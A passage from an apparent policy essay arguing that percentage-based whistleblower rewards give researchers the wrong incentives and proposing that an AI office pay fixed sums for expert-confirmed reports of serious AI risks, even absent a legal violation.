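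A percentage reward also gives the wrong incentive here. A researcher who persuaded officials to have the missing tests completed before launch would earn nothing if no law required them, while one who waited for an illegal launch and a large fine might become rich. The Justice Department (2026) moved towards earlier payment in October by announcing a programme that pays an up-front award for fraud tips that lead to criminal charges, but the award still depends on a crime.

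An AI office could instead pay a fixed sum when a report reveals a serious risk that independent experts confirm, even if no one has broken the law. The experts would sometimes disagree, and the sum would rarely match the value of a senior researcher's shares. But the researcher would have no reason to wait for the company to break the law before reporting, and officials could judge the report on test results before anyone got hurt.
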